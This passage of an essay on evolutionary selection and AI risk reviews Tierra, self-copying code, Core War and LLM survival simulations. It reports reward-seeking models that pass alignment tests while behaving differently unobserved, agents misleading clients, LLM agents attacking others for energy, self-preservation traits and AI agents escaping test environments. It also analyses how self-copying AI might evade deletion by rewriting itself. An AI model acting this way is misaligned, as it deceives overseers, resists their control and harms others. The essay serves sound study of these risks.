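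The fault is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Suppose the token market also fined agents for mistakes. An average agent from the end of the accuracy market would write 283 more tokens per answer than one from the token market, but would be wrong 84 percentage points less often. It would do better overall if the fine were more than about 337 units (283/0.84), and the fine in the accuracy market was 500. This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that buyers and regulators can make competition safer, at least for faults they can measure.

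Reward-seeking is harder to correct because the behaviour that people check may look fine. Boudry cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to improve alignment. Boudry calls the rise in models' scores on alignment tests "domestication working as advertised". But a reward-seeker would also do well on those tests. Rising scores are still some evidence of progress, since a model that behaves badly even in tests is worse. They can't show how a model would behave when it thinks nobody is checking.

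None of the AI experiments produced anything like an attack on a rival. Pilgrim's agents harmed their customers with wrong answers and never interacted with one another. The models that El and Zou trained sometimes misled their readers, and Ying's agents misled clients to win contracts. Winning a contract by lying is selfish in the biological sense if it helps an agent's design spread at a competitor's expense, but it is closer to a cuckoo's deception than to a lion's attack. The only aggression came from the second line of foxes, which breeders had selected for it.

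## What happens when nobody selects the programs

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs could evolve without anyone choosing the winners (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The programs did nothing but copy themselves, and Ray gave them no task and no scores. Those that copied themselves quickly enough, before the system deleted them, left descendants that became common.

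### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra's memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and each program got a slice of processor time in turn. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest first, though programs that made many errors were deleted sooner. It also flipped one bit at random for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. A program of 80 instructions therefore had roughly a 3% to 8% chance of a mutation each time it copied itself.

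Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program, the "ancestor". It found its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, worked out its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself there. About 375 copies soon filled the memory.

A single flipped bit produced a parasite by turning the marker at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. Ray had prevented programs from overwriting each other but not from running each other's code, so the offspring used the copying routine of a nearby ancestor. They had little more than half as much to copy as the ancestor did.

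| Program | Length in instructions | How it copied itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own code |
| Parasite | 45 | With a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own code, which the 45-instruction parasite could not exploit for long |
| Parasite that overcame resistance | 51 | With a resistant host's copying routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own code and the processor time of parasites |
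| Social program | 61 | Only beside a similar program |
| Cheat | 27 | By capturing processor time that passed between social programs |

Parasites could not wipe out the ancestors, because they failed to copy themselves when too few ancestors were nearby. The numbers of both rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey often do. Ars Electronica explains that resistant hosts did not keep a record of their size and location, so a parasite that ran their code lost its own record too. The hosts had to measure themselves again before every copy, which used processor time. Some parasites overcame this resistance by measuring themselves again as well.

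When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own size and location with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processor time to make hyper-parasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which Ray thought cooperation could evolve more easily. The social programs that spread next were 24% shorter than the ancestor but could copy themselves only if a similar neighbour passed control back to them. The 27-instruction cheats sat between two such neighbours and intercepted control as it passed.

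Tierra is good evidence for Müller and colleagues' claim that parasitism and cheating can evolve in very simple systems. It doesn't show that evolved programs will attack each other, because Ray barred programs from overwriting each other. This ban provided only part of the encapsulation that Miller and Drexler proposed, and the parasites exploited the lack of the rest.

In one experiment, adding a parasite kept the programs more varied. When Ray put self-copying programs of 20 different lengths together without mutation, only eight lengths remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 remained, including the parasite. He also split the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, which could copy themselves only with each other's help. They formed a stable partnership, but he did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved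 in Tierra on their own.

### Self-copying code from random programs

Ray had to write the self-copying ancestor himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with no self-copying program. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest had no effect. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves.

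Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. In 1,000 runs of only 128 rounds, there were just three takeovers, which indicates that self-copiers were seldom present from the start. Even when the researchers added a working self-copier they had written, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs.

Unlike in Tierra, a program could multiply only by overwriting another string. At first programs mostly destroyed random code, but once self-copiers were common, they destroyed each other. This meets the definition of aggression, since it harms a rival. But it is weak evidence about whether selection favors aggression, because the set-up allowed no peaceful way to reproduce.

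Populations became more complicated when the team used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, and let programs interact only with their neighbours on a grid. Several kinds of self-copier often coexisted, and some seemed to depend on one another. Programs that copied memory more efficiently usually replaced them later. In another programming language, SUBLEQ, no self-copier appeared even after billions of program runs. The shortest one the team could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. Both were much longer than the first self-copiers in the other languages.

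Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Members of the same group revised this conclusion two years later. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that could detect a self-copier before it spread. Interacting programs produced the first one after about 5 million programs on average, while generating programs at random, but with a higher proportion of useful instructions, produced one in about every 94,000. Limiting how far programs could combine pieces of copied code stopped self-copiers from taking over, but not from appearing.

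Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the new paper, had used these experiments to support his view that mergers drive complexity. They now support it less well. Knierim and colleagues still think that exchanging genes is important in biology, but they no longer consider these interactions a good model of that exchange. Their distinction between appearing and spreading also matters for AI, because an AI system that can copy itself won't become common unless it copies itself faster than people delete it.

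### Programs bred to fight

In the 1984 game Core War, programs fight for control of a simulated computer. They share a memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and unlike Tierra's programs, they can overwrite each other. A program can kill an opponent by placing an invalid instruction where the opponent will run it. The last program still running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify these programs. In each round, they bred a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. At every step of a battle, the programs still alive split a fixed number of points. Two programs that both lasted to the end got 1 point each. If one killed the other halfway through, the killer got 1.5 points and the victim got 0.5. The researchers were rewarding killing directly, much as the breeders of the second line of foxes chose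 the most aggressive animals. Their result is therefore not evidence that programs become aggressive when nobody selects them.

The experiment shows how well selection works when a language model supplies the mutations. Programs the model wrote without selection beat 1.7% of human-written opponents on average. The researchers also bred a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these programs beat 89% of the 294, but the average one beat or tied with only 28%. Breeding against a growing list of past winners produced programs that did better against unfamiliar opponents. One program from the project beat 80% of the human-written ones. Separate runs also became slightly more alike in how their programs performed, though not in their code.

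### Language models with no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a simulated world without telling them to survive. Agents moved around a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out died. Agents could gain 50 units by reaching an energy source, use 150 to reproduce, give energy to others, or kill another agent and take its energy. The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

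In a test where energy was plentiful and agents could neither share nor attack, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami then allowed sharing and attacking, and limited the population to 60. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared and kept trying to reproduce. The researchers give percentages for attacks and sharing only for a much harsher test, in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source.

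| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% of trials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in 50%. The percentages and their spread suggest that there were six trials per model and that GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

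Selection within the simulation can't explain the attacks. Both agents in a trial usually ran on the same model with the same instructions, there were no earlier generations, and the model's weights did not change. An attack also couldn't help an agent reproduce, because that required 150 units of energy. Taking the other agent's energy would give it 40 at most, and there was nothing else to collect.

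Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training text, in which people constantly reason about how to survive. That explanation is more plausible, and it fits the large effect that one sentence had on GPT-4o. The prompt may also have suggested the attacks, since it stated that agents could "attack and kill" others for energy and would die if they ran out. The researchers got similar behaviour in early tests with just "attack", but the agents still had information about what they would gain from an attack.

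"Survival instinct" is too strong a name for what they found. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in only 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the route was safe. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed for energy in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time, a combination that would be unlikely in an animal with a general drive to survive.

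Later experiments also found that behaviour depends heavily on the situation. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), attacks almost tripled when agents could see how much their neighbours had, but the average survival rate stayed at 55% and roughly twice as many runs ended in coexistence. Without this information, attacks were rare, yet 39 of 48 runs ended with nearly every agent dead. The number of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how a population of agents will fare.

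*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let groups of five agents write their own rules for sharing a fishery. Writing their own rules raised the whole group's chance of survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to support everyone. Agents sacrificed both their companions and themselves, and their willingness to do so depended partly on a single sentence in the prompt. Agents with resources in reserve were much less willing to expel anyone.

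In *The Energy Society* (2026), every token an agent wrote used some of the budget that kept it running, and agents in the competitive version sometimes gave one another self-serving advice. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links misbehaviour under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers can measure inside a model. These results make it more likely that models have learned some self-protective behaviour, but they don't show that competition between AI systems produced it.

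### Would deleting self-copying AI breed resistance?

If self-copying AI systems started to evolve outside anyone's control, people would try to delete them. Müller and colleagues expect these attempts to select for systems that resist deletion, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, unless control is "100% efficient". Boudry largely accepts this.

Suppose there are a million self-copying programs. Each day, every program makes one copy of itself, and then defenders find and delete 90% of the total. The population shrinks to a fifth of its size each day and is gone in about nine days. But suppose one of the original programs can hide and passes this ability to its copies, so that defenders catch only 40% of its descendants each day. That line grows by 20% a day and, unless bad luck ends it early, reaches about a million programs after 76 days.

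However, control doesn't have to be completely efficient to prevent this. If defenders improve and catch 60% of the hidden programs each day, that line shrinks too. They need to delete every variant faster than it multiplies, but they don't need to catch every copy at once, just as people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. New variants could still keep appearing as long as any programs survived.

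Boudry expects an arms race between escaped AI systems and defenders, with no permanent winner. He points out that computer viruses and the people who fight them have adapted to each other for decades without a true catastrophe, even though some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. He thinks defenders would use obedient AI systems to hunt the escaped ones. In his view, escaped AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

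Malware seldom changes the way bacteria do. Most computer viruses have no source of mutations, and Ray points out that a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it, a problem he designed Tierra's language to avoid. Viruses that alter their own code mostly change how they look to a scanner, and new abilities usually come from human authors.

Computers infected with the Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, looked for new instructions each day at 250 internet addresses that the worm calculated from the date. After defenders began to register or block those addresses first, the worm's programmers released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. They could write that change because they understood the defence, and no mutation could plausibly have produced it.

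So imperfect defences do lead to malware that evades them, as Müller and colleagues would predict, but mainly because they give malware writers a reason to write something new. The changes these people make can be much cleverer than mutations. The changes stop when the writers lose interest or the police catch them, whereas resistant bacteria keep multiplying regardless of what anyone wants.

This also limits how much comfort Boudry can take from the history of malware. Most of that history consists of contests between people, and many attackers wanted money or secrets, which they could get only if their victims' computers kept working. A population of evolving AI systems would also need working computers, but it might not need the people who own them. The chytrid fungus, which has wiped out whole species of frogs while surviving in others, is an exception to Boudry's further claim in *What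 Does AI Want?* that parasites almost never kill off their hosts.

AI could also remove the obstacle that has kept malware from evolving. Random mutations usually break code, but the Core War experiment shows that even a fairly weak language model can make useful changes to it. An AI system that copied itself and rewrote its own code could respond to a defence as Conficker's authors did, and pass the improvement on to its copies. Neither bacteria nor today's ordinary malware can do both. Defenders would have the same tools, and a large AI model needs far more computing power than a virus, which should make its copies easier to find. The history of malware is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that defenders could contain the first clumsy self-copying systems, but a much weaker reason to expect that they could contain systems that are good at redesigning themselves.

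In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other computer systems. There is no evidence that selection favoured them for doing so. Even Müller and colleagues accept that AI systems' ability to copy themselves did not come from evolution. To show selection, researchers would need to find that escaped agents left more copies than others, and that the copies inherited the tendency to escape. Training could also favour escape, even if no agent copied itself, if breaking out helped a model score higher on its tasks. Researchers could test this by comparing versions of one model from different stages of training, as Højmark and colleagues did for reward-seeking.
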